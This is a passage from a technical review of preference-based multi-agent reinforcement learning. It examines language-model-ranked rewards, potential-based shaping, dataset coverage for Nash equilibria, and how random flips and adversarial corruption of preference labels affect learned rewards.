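To test how much repeated answers help, Lin and colleagues added random errors to correct rankings in the grid world with two locked doors. They varied the accuracy from 60% to 90% and the number of answers per pair from one to ten. At 60% accuracy, the average return rose from zero with one answer to almost the best possible with ten. If the errors are independent, the majority of ten such answers picks the right state 63% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time, with ties in the other 20%. The scoring function also averages over neighbouring states,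 so a near-optimal policy is plausible.

This experiment shows repetition under ideal conditions, because the errors were independent by construction. In a more relevant test with real answers, Lin and colleagues asked Mixtral about each pair five times, using between 1,000 and 2,200 pairs per task, and trained policies with five random seeds. Score differences based on five answers gave the fastest learning and the highest returns in all four tasks, so the improvement isn't limited to artificial errors. But five answers per pair require five times as many queries, and the study didn't test using the extra queries on new pairs instead.

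If a prompt suggests the wrong criterion, a language model can apply it consistently, so repeating the query is unlikely to fix the error. In an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the robot was supposed to move forward without falling over, but the prompt asked the language models to compare its speed in two consecutive states. With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the plain score led to better policies than score differences did. Lin and colleagues suspect that these weaker models' rankings encouraged the robot to go faster and faster.

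### When score differences leave the goal unchanged

Score differences resemble potential-based reward shaping, a well-known way of giving an agent hints without changing its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the original result for a single agent. A designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

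to the task's own reward. The best policies stay the same because nearly everything cancels when F accumulates over time. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In the end only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proof to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. The Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, therefore stay the same.

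The agents may still settle on a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate on the risky path in 72% of runs. Shaping with a potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, while a potential that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0% and led the agents to the safe path. Devlin and Kudenko also tested fixed bonuses that were not potential-based, with the largest for a mismatch. The agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

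This also gives a reason for LCA's assumption about teammates. If both agents choose at random, the risky path is worth 0 on average, so a labeller who expected random play would prefer the safe path. A labeller who expected good teammates would rank the risky path higher, much as the helpful potential does. However, if the language model ranks the situations badly, even a correctly constructed potential can make the team settle on a worse outcome.

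The guarantee has conditions that LCA does not meet. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers rewards added to a task reward, not rewards that replace it. In episodes that end, the potential of the final state must also be independent of the agent's actions, and designers usually set it to zero. Without a task reward, a reward that met these conditions would be useless, because every policy would earn the same return, −Φ(s₀). The single-agent method uses score differences without the environment's reward, so it can work only because its reward departs from the exact form.

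One departure is that the reward contains no γ, although the agents still discount future rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted score differences add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T).

The term in brackets is the return from the plain score before the last step. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, rewarding score differences is therefore the same as using the plain score as the reward and then giving the final state's score forever. In a task that never ends, score differences and the plain score have the same best policies.

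In a task that ends when the agent succeeds, the choice between plain scores and score differences can determine whether the agent earns more by finishing or by waiting near the goal. Suppose the goal has a score of 3, the cell next to it has a score of 2.9, and γ = 0.99. Under the plain score, entering the goal earns a reward of 3 once, while standing beside it earns 2.9 per step, for a discounted total of up to 290. Under score differences, entering the goal earns 0.1 and standing beside it earns nothing. This probably explains part of why, in the single-agent study by Lin and colleagues, policies trained on the plain score often failed without the right penalty per step, whereas score differences worked with a range of penalties.

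### The zero reward for standing still

LCA also gives an agent zero reward for any step on which it stays still. This rule doesn't fit the guarantee, though it makes sense for credit assignment, since an idle agent should not be rewarded for its teammates' progress.

An agent's score can change while the agent stands still, because the state includes its teammates. Suppose the first agent's score is 1 higher whenever its teammate stands on a switch, and the teammate keeps stepping on and off. With ordinary score differences, the first agent alternately gains 1 and loses 1. Under LCA's rule, it can collect every gain and avoid every loss by moving whenever the teammate steps on and freezing whenever the teammate steps off. After 100 steps it has 50 points, although the team has achieved nothing. Without the rule, its total before discounting could never exceed its highest score minus its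 starting score.

The rule would be harmless if each agent's score depended only on its own position, because the difference would already be zero. Even then it wouldn't match the exact shaping formula, under which an agent that stays in a state with a score of 5 receives 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05.

Standing still can also be the right action, for example when an agent has to hold down a switch so that another can pass through a door. Under the rule, the agent earns zero reward for holding the switch. It may still learn to stay if the language model's rankings lead to a negative reward for leaving. But if they also lead to a positive reward for some step away from the switch, the rule favours leaving.

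*ARMS* (2026), which also learns rewards for teams with sparse feedback, proves that a learned reward can replace the task reward in deterministic environments without changing the equilibria. The learned reward must rank all of an agent's trajectories in the same order as the task reward, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow. LCA's rule can break this condition because, as with the first agent's 50 points, it can rank a trajectory that achieves nothing above one that solves the task.

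LCA may still work in practice. Agents may never discover how to exploit the rule, especially if their teammates have no reason to step on and off a switch. But because the rule can be exploited, the case for LCA has to come from experiments.

### The experiments with teams

Lin and colleagues tested LCA on Two-Switch, which involves operating switches, Victim-Rubble, which involves reaching victims among rubble, and Pistonball. In Pistonball, a row of pistons must move a ball to one side by rising and falling at the right moments. Only the pistons near the ball affect it at any time, so the task suits a method that judges agents separately. A piston can also be useful while still, because once it has risen behind the ball, it stops the ball from rolling back.

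Lin and colleagues report that LCA learned faster and reached higher returns than the baselines VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. They also compared one, two and four answers per pair, and concluded that learning from repeated answers reduces the effect of ranking errors.

Each result comes from only three random seeds. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time. A large, consistent lead over VDN or QMIX is still credible, but small differences between two and four answers are not.

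The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. None of the three receives the language model's rankings, so LCA starts with knowledge about the task that the others have to learn from a sparse reward. Its lead could come from having any sensible reward at every step, from judging the agents separately, or from using score differences. The baselines do not include a plain two-phase reward, which gives each agent its learned score directly. In the single-agent study, score differences usually beat this reward in the grid worlds, but not on the hopping robot with the weaker language models, so the result for teams is hard to predict.

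Two further controls would help. One is to ask the same language model a single joint question about the whole team, with everything else unchanged, which would test LCA's central idea. The other is to use a short program in place of the language model to rank states by each agent's distance to its next target. In the single-agent grid worlds, GPT-4's rankings agreed with such hand-written rules at least 98% of the time. Where such a rule exists, the language model mainly saves the effort of writing it, so LCA would be more valuable in tasks where nobody can write one.

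Researchers can also use a simulator to check the individual rankings. Difference rewards, which Tumer and co-authors combine with potential-based shaping, measure an agent's contribution to the team's performance, typically by comparing the team's result with the result if the agent were absent or took a default action. Despite the similar name, LCA's score differences compare two moments in time and leave out this counterfactual. Replaying recorded steps with one agent's action replaced would show how often the language model credits an agent that made no difference.

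## Agents with separate interests and the data they need

The methods described so far assume that all the agents share a goal. Even LCA gives each agent its own reward only to divide the credit for a common result. When agents have different goals, there is no team return to maximise, and one agent's labeller may prefer the trajectory that another's rejects. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) studies this case. It starts from a fixed dataset in which every pair of trajectories has one preference label per agent, and looks for policies from which no agent could gain by switching alone.

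### Games with one reward per agent

The standard model is the general-sum Markov game, in which each agent i receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a), unlike in a Dec-POMDP. The agents' rewards need not be related. In the special case of a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

The Bradley-Terry model applies to each agent separately, with agent i's total reward Rᵢ in place of the team's. Suppose robots from two companies meet in a narrow corridor, and each can give way or push ahead. If both give way, each earns 3. If only one pushes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both push, each earns 1. Each robot's labeller compares a recording of both robots giving way with one of the first robot pushing past the second. The first robot's labeller prefers the recording where both give way with probability 0.12, and the second's prefers it with probability 0.95. The labellers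 usually disagree because their robots' rewards differ, not because either labeller is making a mistake.

Let Vᵢ(π) be agent i's expected total reward under the joint policy π, and let π₋ᵢ be the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from this:

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [max Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)],

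where the maximum is over all policies πᵢ′ that agent i could switch to. If both robots give way, each could gain 2 by pushing, so the gap is 4. If both push, a robot that gave way would fall from 1 to 0, so the gap is zero. The equilibrium is worse for both robots than mutual courtesy.

Preference labels on trajectories of equal length still don't determine the overall level of each agent's reward. This is harmless if the game has a fixed length, because adding a constant to an agent's reward at every step raises both terms in that agent's bracket equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

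The size of reward differences matters more, because some games have only mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random with particular probabilities. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first earns 9 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and 0 otherwise, while the second earns 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the second player shows heads 10% of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for the first. If the first player earned 2 instead of 9 for two heads, the second would show heads a third of the time. Error-free labels on single rounds are the same in both games, so the algorithm could guess a reward of 2 when the true reward is 9. Its policies would then have a Nash gap of about 1.2.

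### Why recordings of the equilibrium are not enough

An algorithm can fail even if its dataset contains the equilibrium and unlimited labels. Consider two possible games in which two players each choose X or Y. In both games, matching choices give each player 0, while different choices give the winner 1 and the loser −1. In game 1, X beats Y, so both players choose X at equilibrium. In game 2, Y beats X, so both choose Y.

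| Players' choices | Rewards in game 1 | Rewards in game 2 | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| X, Y | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | No |
| Y, X | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | No |
| Y, Y | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |

The dataset contains the equilibrium of whichever game the players are in, but every recorded reward is zero. Each preference label is therefore equally likely to favor either option, and no number of labels can distinguish the games.

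No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose it returns policies that play X with probabilities p and q. In game 1, switching to X would earn the first player 1 − q and the second 1 − p. Their current rewards add up to zero, so the Nash gap is 2 − p − q. In game 2, the gap is p + q by the same calculation. The two gaps add up to 2, so the policies have a gap of at least 1 in one of the games. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives a gap of exactly 1 in both.

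Records of one player deviating can distinguish the two games. When comparing (X, Y) with (X, X), the first player's labeller prefers (X, Y) with probability 0.73 in game 1 and 0.27 in game 2. A few dozen such labels would usually identify the game.

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) established this limit for datasets that contain rewards. Zhang and colleagues extend it to preference labels, which contain less information than rewards.

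Imitating equilibrium players doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an expert guard always catches intruders at the back door, so expert intruders never try it. Recordings of their play then don't show how the guard would respond there, so a policy that copies the guard perfectly in every recorded situation may still let an intruder in. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that an imitation algorithm that cannot ask the experts for more demonstrations may be unable to learn an equilibrium if its data doesn't sufficiently cover deviations from the experts' strategies.

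### Single-policy, unilateral and uniform coverage

Theorists distinguish three levels of coverage. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) defines them for two players and orders them by strength, and the table extends the definitions to more agents. The last two columns show how many joint actions the recordings need to contain in a one-step game where each agent has ten actions and the equilibrium involves no randomness.

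| Coverage | What the recordings must cover | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent | 19 | 91 |
| Uniform | All joint behaviour | 100 | 10 billion |

Unilateral coverage requires data for exactly the comparisons that define a Nash equilibrium, in which one agent deviates while the others keep their strategies. It doesn't require data on two agents deviating at once, so the data needed grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially.

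Coverage is also a matter of degree. A common measure divides how often a policy reaches a state and joint action by how often that combination occurs in the recordings. The largest of these ratios is called C. If a deviating agent always pushes ahead but only 1% of the recordings show this, the ratio is 100. Error bounds typically grow with √C and shrink with the square root of the number of recordings, so this dataset would need about 100 times as many recordings as one with a ratio of 1 to get the same error bound.

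Cui and Du proved that unilateral coverage is sufficient in two-player zero-sum Markov games, and necessary in the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that some games require less coverage. If a few recordings rule out any benefit from an action, the algorithm doesn't need an accurate estimate of how bad the action is. It needs good coverage only of the deviations that might still benefit a player.

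Nobody can check unilateral coverage without knowing the equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the condition circular for this reason, and instead measures coverage relative to a known reference policy. It penalizes agents for moving away from that policy with a KL term, much like the one in O-MAPL's objective.

The penalty changes the equilibrium. In game 1, if the reference policy chooses X and Y equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, both agents play X with probability 0.73 instead of 1. These policies have a Nash gap of 0.54 in the game without the penalty. Keeping the agents close to known behaviour makes the coverage condition easier to check, but it partly gives up the goal of finding an equilibrium of the original game.

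### What the labels themselves must cover

Even if every relevant action appears in the dataset, the labels may not reveal its reward. Suppose the recordings contain (X, X) and (X, Y) equally often, but each labelled pair compares two recordings of (X, X) or two recordings of (X, Y). Both recordings in a pair then have the same total reward, so the labels contain no information about which choice is better.

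Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) therefore state two conditions in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, which studies the same kind of dataset when some of its records are corrupted. The recorded steps must cover the transitions, meaning how the environment responds to joint actions. The differences between the two trajectories in each pair must cover the rewards. An algorithm that observed rewards directly would need only the first condition.

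Their uniform version of the reward condition is too strong as printed, because no dataset can satisfy it. They work with linear Markov games, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and joint action. Since the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, some fixed weighted sum of the features also equals 1 at every step. Over H steps this sum adds up to H in both trajectories of any pair, so their total features never differ in this direction, but the condition requires variation in every direction.

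The missing direction corresponds to adding a constant to the reward at every step. This constant cancels in the Nash gap, so requiring coverage of the remaining directions should be enough. So the problem is probably in how the condition is stated, not in the general approach.

### How unilateral coverage leads to an equilibrium

The positive result by Zhang and colleagues is that an algorithm can find an approximate Nash equilibrium from preference labels if the dataset has unilateral coverage. It assumes that every agent's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the game is linear. The theoretical procedure works as follows:

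1. For each agent, it finds the reward function that best explains the labels, together with all others that explain them almost as well.
2. For each joint policy, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of what each agent earns now and an optimistic estimate of what that agent could earn by switching alone.
3. It adds up the differences between these estimates and returns the joint policy with the smallest total.

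Game 1 shows why this works. Suppose the dataset covers every combination except (Y, Y), and the labels determine each recorded reward to within 0.1. At (X, X), each player may earn as little as −0.1 and could earn at most 0.1 by switching, so the estimated gap, summed over both players, is 0.4. At (Y, Y), each player's reward is unknown and could be as low as −1, while switching to X could earn up to 1.1, so the estimated gap is 4.2. The algorithm therefore chooses (X, X), the true equilibrium, even though the dataset has no record of (Y, Y).

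The general argument has the same structure. If the estimates are valid bounds, the estimated gap is never smaller than the true one. The algorithm picks the policy with the smallest estimated gap, so the estimated gap of its choice is no larger than the equilibrium's. The equilibrium's true gap is zero, so its estimated gap comes entirely from uncertainty about the equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it. Unilateral coverage limits this uncertainty, and more labelled pairs reduce it.

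Using a separate uncertainty term for every joint action would bring back the exponential growth with the number of agents that unilateral coverage avoids. Zhang and colleagues adapt a solution from Cui and Du's *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), which assigns one uncertainty term to each joint strategy as a whole.

This saves data but not computing time. A small game with two agents, ten states and five actions per agent already has about 95 trillion pairs of deterministic policies to compare. Nika and colleagues note that computing Nash equilibria in general-sum games is intractable, so they settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium to get an efficient algorithm. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal can coordinate the agents' actions, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and act on its own.

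### The practical algorithm

Zhang and colleagues therefore use an ordinary two-phase pipeline in their experiments, with two additions.

One is a regulariser that smooths rewards over time. In its basic form, it adds the squared difference between the rewards at neighbouring steps,

Σₜ (r̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − r̂ᵢ(sₜ, aₜ))²,

to the usual loss. A total reward of 3 over three steps could be 3, 0 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1. Both versions explain a label on the segment equally well, but the uneven one has a penalty of 9 and the even one has no penalty. The regulariser thus chooses among reward functions that the labels leave tied. Zhang and colleagues report that the more uniform rewards improved reward learning.

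Smoothing makes sense when progress is gradual, such as when agents spread out to cover several locations. It is riskier when success is a single event. If a pursuer earns a reward only for touching its target, smoothing may move some of that reward to steps where the pursuer is close but not touching. The pursuer could then earn more by staying near the target than by catching it.

The other addition is a penalty for behaviour that is rare in the recordings. The algorithm first trains a reference policy π_ref to imitate them, and then trains the agents on the learned reward plus

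β log π_ref(a | s).

With β = 0.5, an action that the reference policy chooses half the time loses 0.3 points, and one that it chooses 1% of the time loses 2.3. The rare action therefore needs a learned reward about 2 points higher to be worthwhile. This makes it harder for the agents to exploit a reward model's errors about unfamiliar behaviour.

Unlike O-MAPL's KL penalty, this term does not depend on how often the new policy chooses an action. If two actions have equal learned rewards and the recordings contain them 60% and 40% of the time, a KL penalty alone would keep that mixture. The term used here makes it best to choose the more common action every time. This is harmless in many team tasks but harmful in a game that requires unpredictable play.

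The penalty also treats deviations in the opposite way from the theory. The theoretical procedure uses an optimistic estimate of what an agent could gain by deviating, so it avoids policies whose deviations are too poorly covered by the data. The practical penalty makes rare deviations look unattractive. Suppose the recordings from game 1 contain almost only (Y, Y). With a large enough penalty, (Y, Y) looks stable, although either player could gain 1 by switching to X. The theoretical procedure would account for the possibility that the switch might be profitable. The penalty can prevent reckless policies, but it can also hide the deviations that show a policy is not an equilibrium.

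*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games with a KL penalty, an ordinary least-squares estimate of the payoffs is enough under unilateral coverage, with no correction for uncertainty. That result is for a game that includes the penalty from the start, whereas the reference term here is added to a method whose theory concerns an unpenalised equilibrium.

### Experiments with expert and mixed recordings

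Zhang and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, where simple agents move on a plane. In Spread, the agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other can identify, so they need to communicate. In Tag, pursuers chase a target, but Zhang and colleagues made the task cooperative, so it no longer tests learning between opponents.

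Zhang and colleagues varied the composition of the dataset. One version contained only expert play, while others also included recordings in which a single agent departed from expert play, or recordings of weaker teams. They then trained policies with VDN and measured the return. They also varied the two additions to the algorithm and tried teams of four to seven agents.

They conclude that the experiments confirm the importance of unilateral coverage and that the penalty made training more stable and effective. The evidence for the penalty is more direct, because it is a practical addition and can be judged by whether it improves the return, while the theorem is about the Nash gap, which they did not measure.

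A policy can have both a high return and a large Nash gap. In the corridor game, a team trained on the sum of the two robots' rewards would learn to give way, which gives the highest possible total of 6. The Nash gap is 4, because each robot could gain 2 by pushing while the other gives way. If both robots push, the total is only 2 but the gap is zero. Ranking these two policies by return therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by Nash gap.

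Using VDN also limits what the experiments can test. A team value is only meaningful if the agents share a goal, and VDN normally has each agent choose the action with the highest value. Such policies don't randomise once trained, so they cannot represent the equilibrium of the heads-or-tails game.

Mixed recordings could also help because their labels are more informative, regardless of whether they cover deviations. Two expert teams usually get similar returns, so a label comparing them is nearly random, like the labels on (X, X) and (Y, Y). Comparing an expert team with a weaker one gives the reward model much clearer evidence of which behavior succeeds. This would improve learning even in a single-agent task, where no other agent can exploit a mistake. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare datasets that have the same range of returns but differ in whether one agent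 or several deviate in the weaker recordings.

The tests with larger teams have a similar limitation. If each of seven agents has five actions, an equilibrium and its single-agent deviations make up only 29 of the 78,125 joint actions, so unilateral coverage is still possible in principle. But a team's return doesn't show whether the dataset covered those 29 well enough to rule out a profitable deviation.

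A more direct test is possible in any simulator with the true rewards. After training, researchers could freeze all the policies except one, train that agent against the others on its own true reward, and record how much it gains. The sum of these gains over all agents would be a lower bound on the Nash gap, since each training run might miss the best deviation. The test would be most useful in a game where the agents' interests conflict, using datasets that differ only in whether they contain single-agent deviations.

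### When interests coincide

If all agents have the same reward, the coverage requirement becomes weaker. The team can then act like a single agent that chooses a joint action. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) explains that single-policy coverage is enough to find the best policy for a single agent. The recordings must cover the best joint policy, and the algorithm must be suitably cautious about everything else, but it doesn't need an exact estimate of how bad each deviation would be. With preference labels, it still needs comparisons showing that the best policy is better than the alternatives in the data.

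A best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium in this case, because any agent that could improve its own return would also improve the team's. But a Nash equilibrium is not always a best joint policy. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 2 if they both go right, 1 if they both go left and 0 if they mismatch. Going left together has a Nash gap of zero, since neither agent can gain by changing direction alone, but it gives the team only half the best return. The return is therefore a better measure than the Nash gap for cooperating agents.

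This limits Mu and colleagues' guarantee for separate labellers within a team. Their theoretical procedure changes one agent's policy at a time, keeps the change if that agent's labeller prefers the result, and stops when no labeller prefers any further change. If the two agents start by going left, each labeller rejects a switch to the right by its own agent, because the agents would no longer match. The procedure therefore stops at a Nash equilibrium, as their theorem guarantees. Training on the sum of the learned rewards, as Mu and colleagues do in practice, gives the agents a chance to discover that going right together is better.

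## What random errors and deliberate corruption do to learned rewards

The coverage results assume that each agent's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with that agent's true rewards. Real labellers also press the wrong button, use their own criteria, or have reasons to mislead. Nika and colleagues analyse the worst case for agents with separate interests, in which an attacker rewrites part of the dataset. Milder errors are more common, and their effect on the learned reward depends on their source.

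| Source of surprising labels | Example | What more labels of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry randomness | A labeller picks the slightly worse of two similar segments | Fitted reward differences approach the true ones |
| Random flips | A labeller presses the wrong button in 10% of pairs, whatever they show | Fitted differences approach values that are too small |
| Systematic bias | A labeller always underrates the unit that draws fire | Fitted rewards approach the labeller's own criterion |
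| Adversarial corruption | An attacker reverses chosen labels or edits recordings | The result depends on the attacker's choice |

The randomness in a Bradley-Terry model can by itself flip many preference labels. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from such a model differed from the noise-free ones. These labels are still useful, because the disagreement shows which pairs are close in reward.

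### How random flips shrink reward differences

Suppose a labeller prefers segment A with probability P, and an error then flips each label with probability f. The final label favours A if the labeller preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and a flip occurred. The observed probability is therefore

(1 − f)P + f(1 − P) = (1 − 2f)P + f.

If the probability of preferring one option over another is P = 0.9 and a fraction f = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor that option with probability 0.74. A reward model fitted without accounting for the flips learns a reward difference of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, when the true difference is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

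If a labeler prefers the first of two segments with probability P, and each label is then flipped at random with probability f, the flips multiply the distance between P and 0.5 by 1 − 2f. The order of the two segments therefore stays the same if f is below 0.5, but the algorithm needs more labels to detect the smaller distance. When P is close to 0.5, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2f)², which is about 2.8 times as many at f = 0.2 and 25 times as many at f = 0.4 as with no flips.

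Large differences shrink more than small ones:

| True difference | Fitted, f = 0.1 | Fitted, f = 0.2 | Fitted, f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

If a fraction f of the preference labels is flipped at random, the fitted reward difference between two options cannot exceed log((1 − f)/f). At f = 0.2, a fifth of the labels will favour B even if everyone prefers A, so the fitted difference is at most 1.39.

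Random label errors can distort credit in a team. Suppose a manoeuvre raises one unit's reward by 4 and lowers the rewards of three teammates by 1 each, so the team gains 1. If the labelled pairs vary one agent's behaviour at a time, a model trained with 20% of labels flipped (f = 0.2) learns a gain of 1.32 and three losses of 0.57. The total is −0.39, so the team learns to avoid the manoeuvre, even though the model ranks every labelled pair correctly. Adding comparisons of the whole manoeuvre would raise the learned total, but no sum of individual rewards could then fit all the labels exactly. The same problem arises over time when one large success has to outweigh many small losses.

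Flipping computer-generated labels has a different effect, because those labels usually have no Bradley-Terry randomness. If 20% of them are flipped (f = 0.2), 80% favour the better segment whether the true reward difference is 0.1 or 10. The best-fitting difference for each pair, taken separately, is therefore always 1.39. The flips stop the fitted differences from growing without limit, but they provide no information about how large the true differences are.

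### Correcting for random flips

If f is known, the loss can correct for it by using (1 − 2f)P + f as the predicted probability. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to f = 0.05.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose a correction that doesn't require f. Let z be the predicted reward difference in favour of the preferred segment. They use a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. With flips, the average loss is

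(1 − f)ℓ(z) + fℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f)ℓ(z) + fK.

Random label flips rescale some losses and add a constant, so the same reward function minimises them with or without the flips. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), where z is the predicted reward difference in favour of the labelled choice. If the model predicts a difference of 5 and the label contradicts it, the sigmoid loss is 0.99 and the usual cross-entropy loss is 5.01, so a few flipped labels have much less influence on a confident prediction under the sigmoid loss.

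The disadvantage is that the sigmoid loss recovers only the order of the options. If 73% of labels favour A, the average loss keeps falling as the fitted difference grows, so disagreement among labels can no longer be used to estimate the size of the gap. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough to improve on a reference policy when each decision is a single choice, but the manoeuvre above also requires the sizes of the gaps, because the team has to add up gains and losses across agents.

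### When labellers use the wrong criterion

Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work partly with systematic bias, such as an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. Their theory assumes error rates below 0.5, but this annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5 wrote the better response, so the error rate for those pairs is 1. No loss function can correct this, because the labels contain no information about which response was better. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't help either if it makes the same mistake each time.

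Another approach is to predict which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains an auxiliary model to estimate the probability that each label was flipped, using features that include length. This model needs enough training before it can guide the policy.

Human error rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistakes in 5–10% of human labels. Computer-generated errors at similar rates had little effect in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

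*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of simulated robot-hand movements. The paper treats this as noise, and reports that randomly flipping labels for a simulated four-legged robot also hurt performance as the flip rate approached 50%. But the 60% rate is hard to explain as Bradley-Terry randomness or random flips below 50%, because neither would make people favour the lower reward on average. People may have judged the hand movements by a different criterion from the reward function's. Randomly flipping labels for another robot can't show whether their criterion was wrong.

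### An attacker who chooses what to corrupt

Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change a share ε of the records, both the trajectories and the agents' labels.

The attacker's choice of records matters as much as the number corrupted. If only 50 of 1,000 records show what happens when a particular agent deviates from the equilibrium, an attacker who can corrupt ε = 5% of the records can reverse that agent's label in all 50, and the reward model will learn that a harmful deviation is profitable. Random flips at the same rate would reverse only two or three of them. Robustness therefore depends on coverage, since every relevant comparison needs more records than an attacker can change.

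The other kinds of error also fit this model if they affect few enough records. But a record counts as corrupt if any of its labels is wrong. If a team has five agents and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, 67% of the records contain an error, while the theory allows less than half to be corrupt. The 67% figure exaggerates the damage to the rewards, because the algorithm estimates each agent's reward separately.

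It does so by trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards the records that the current rewards explain worst:

1. The algorithm uses half of the data to estimate how the differences between paired trajectories vary. It rescales the other half accordingly and filters out outliers.
2. Starting with all rewards at zero, it keeps the share 1 − ε of records whose labels are most likely under the current rewards.
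3. It refits the rewards to the records it kept.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

If the model predicts a difference of 3, the loss is 0.05 for a label that agrees and 3.05 for one that disagrees, so the algorithm is much more likely to discard the second. The user must supply ε. If it is too low, corrupted records remain, and if it is too high, the algorithm discards more honest ones.

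Trimming can also discard honest labels that differ from the majority only because of the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. This can make the learned reward differences too large, unlike random flips, which shrink them. Suppose 90 of 100 honest labels favour A and the algorithm discards the 10 that favour B. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the fitted reward difference between A and B grows until it reaches the algorithm's limit on the size of the rewards.

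### From robust rewards to a small estimated gap

Like the procedure by Zhang and colleagues, the algorithm uses pessimistic and optimistic values to find a joint policy with a small estimated Nash gap, but these values must also allow for corruption.

Under uniform coverage, the true reward parameters lie within a known distance of the trimmed estimate. The algorithm uses the lowest and highest rewards within that distance as its pessimistic and optimistic rewards. It then works backwards from the last step, using robust regression to limit the influence of corrupted transitions.

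Suppose every reward in the corridor game is uncertain by 0.2. If both robots push, each has a pessimistic value of 0.8 and an optimistic value of 1.2, so the estimated gap, summed over both robots, is 0.8. If both give way, each has a pessimistic value of 2.8 but could earn up to 5.2 by pushing, so the estimated gap is 4.8. The algorithm correctly chooses the equilibrium, in which both push. If the corruption doubles the uncertainty, the equilibrium's estimated gap also doubles, to 1.6, which illustrates why the first bound is nearly linear in ε.

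Under unilateral coverage, the labels constrain the rewards less tightly. Several quite different reward functions may fit the labels almost equally well, so the learned parameters may be far from the true ones. Robust regression bounds only the average squared prediction error by a multiple of ε, so the typical error is at most proportional to √ε.

Nika and colleagues therefore search among the plausible reward functions for one that makes the equilibrium's gap large, and then minimise the estimated gap under that reward. Each search step should follow the slope of the equilibrium's gap, but the equilibrium is unknown, so they instead use the difference between the average features of the two policies that produced the recordings.

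This shortcut needs testing. In a linear game, the replacement slope is the same at every step and for every agent. If the same policy produced both trajectories in each pair, the slope is zero apart from estimation error, even if the recordings are varied enough for good coverage. The search then barely moves from its random starting point, so it seems unlikely to find an unfavourable reward function.

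### What the three bounds guarantee

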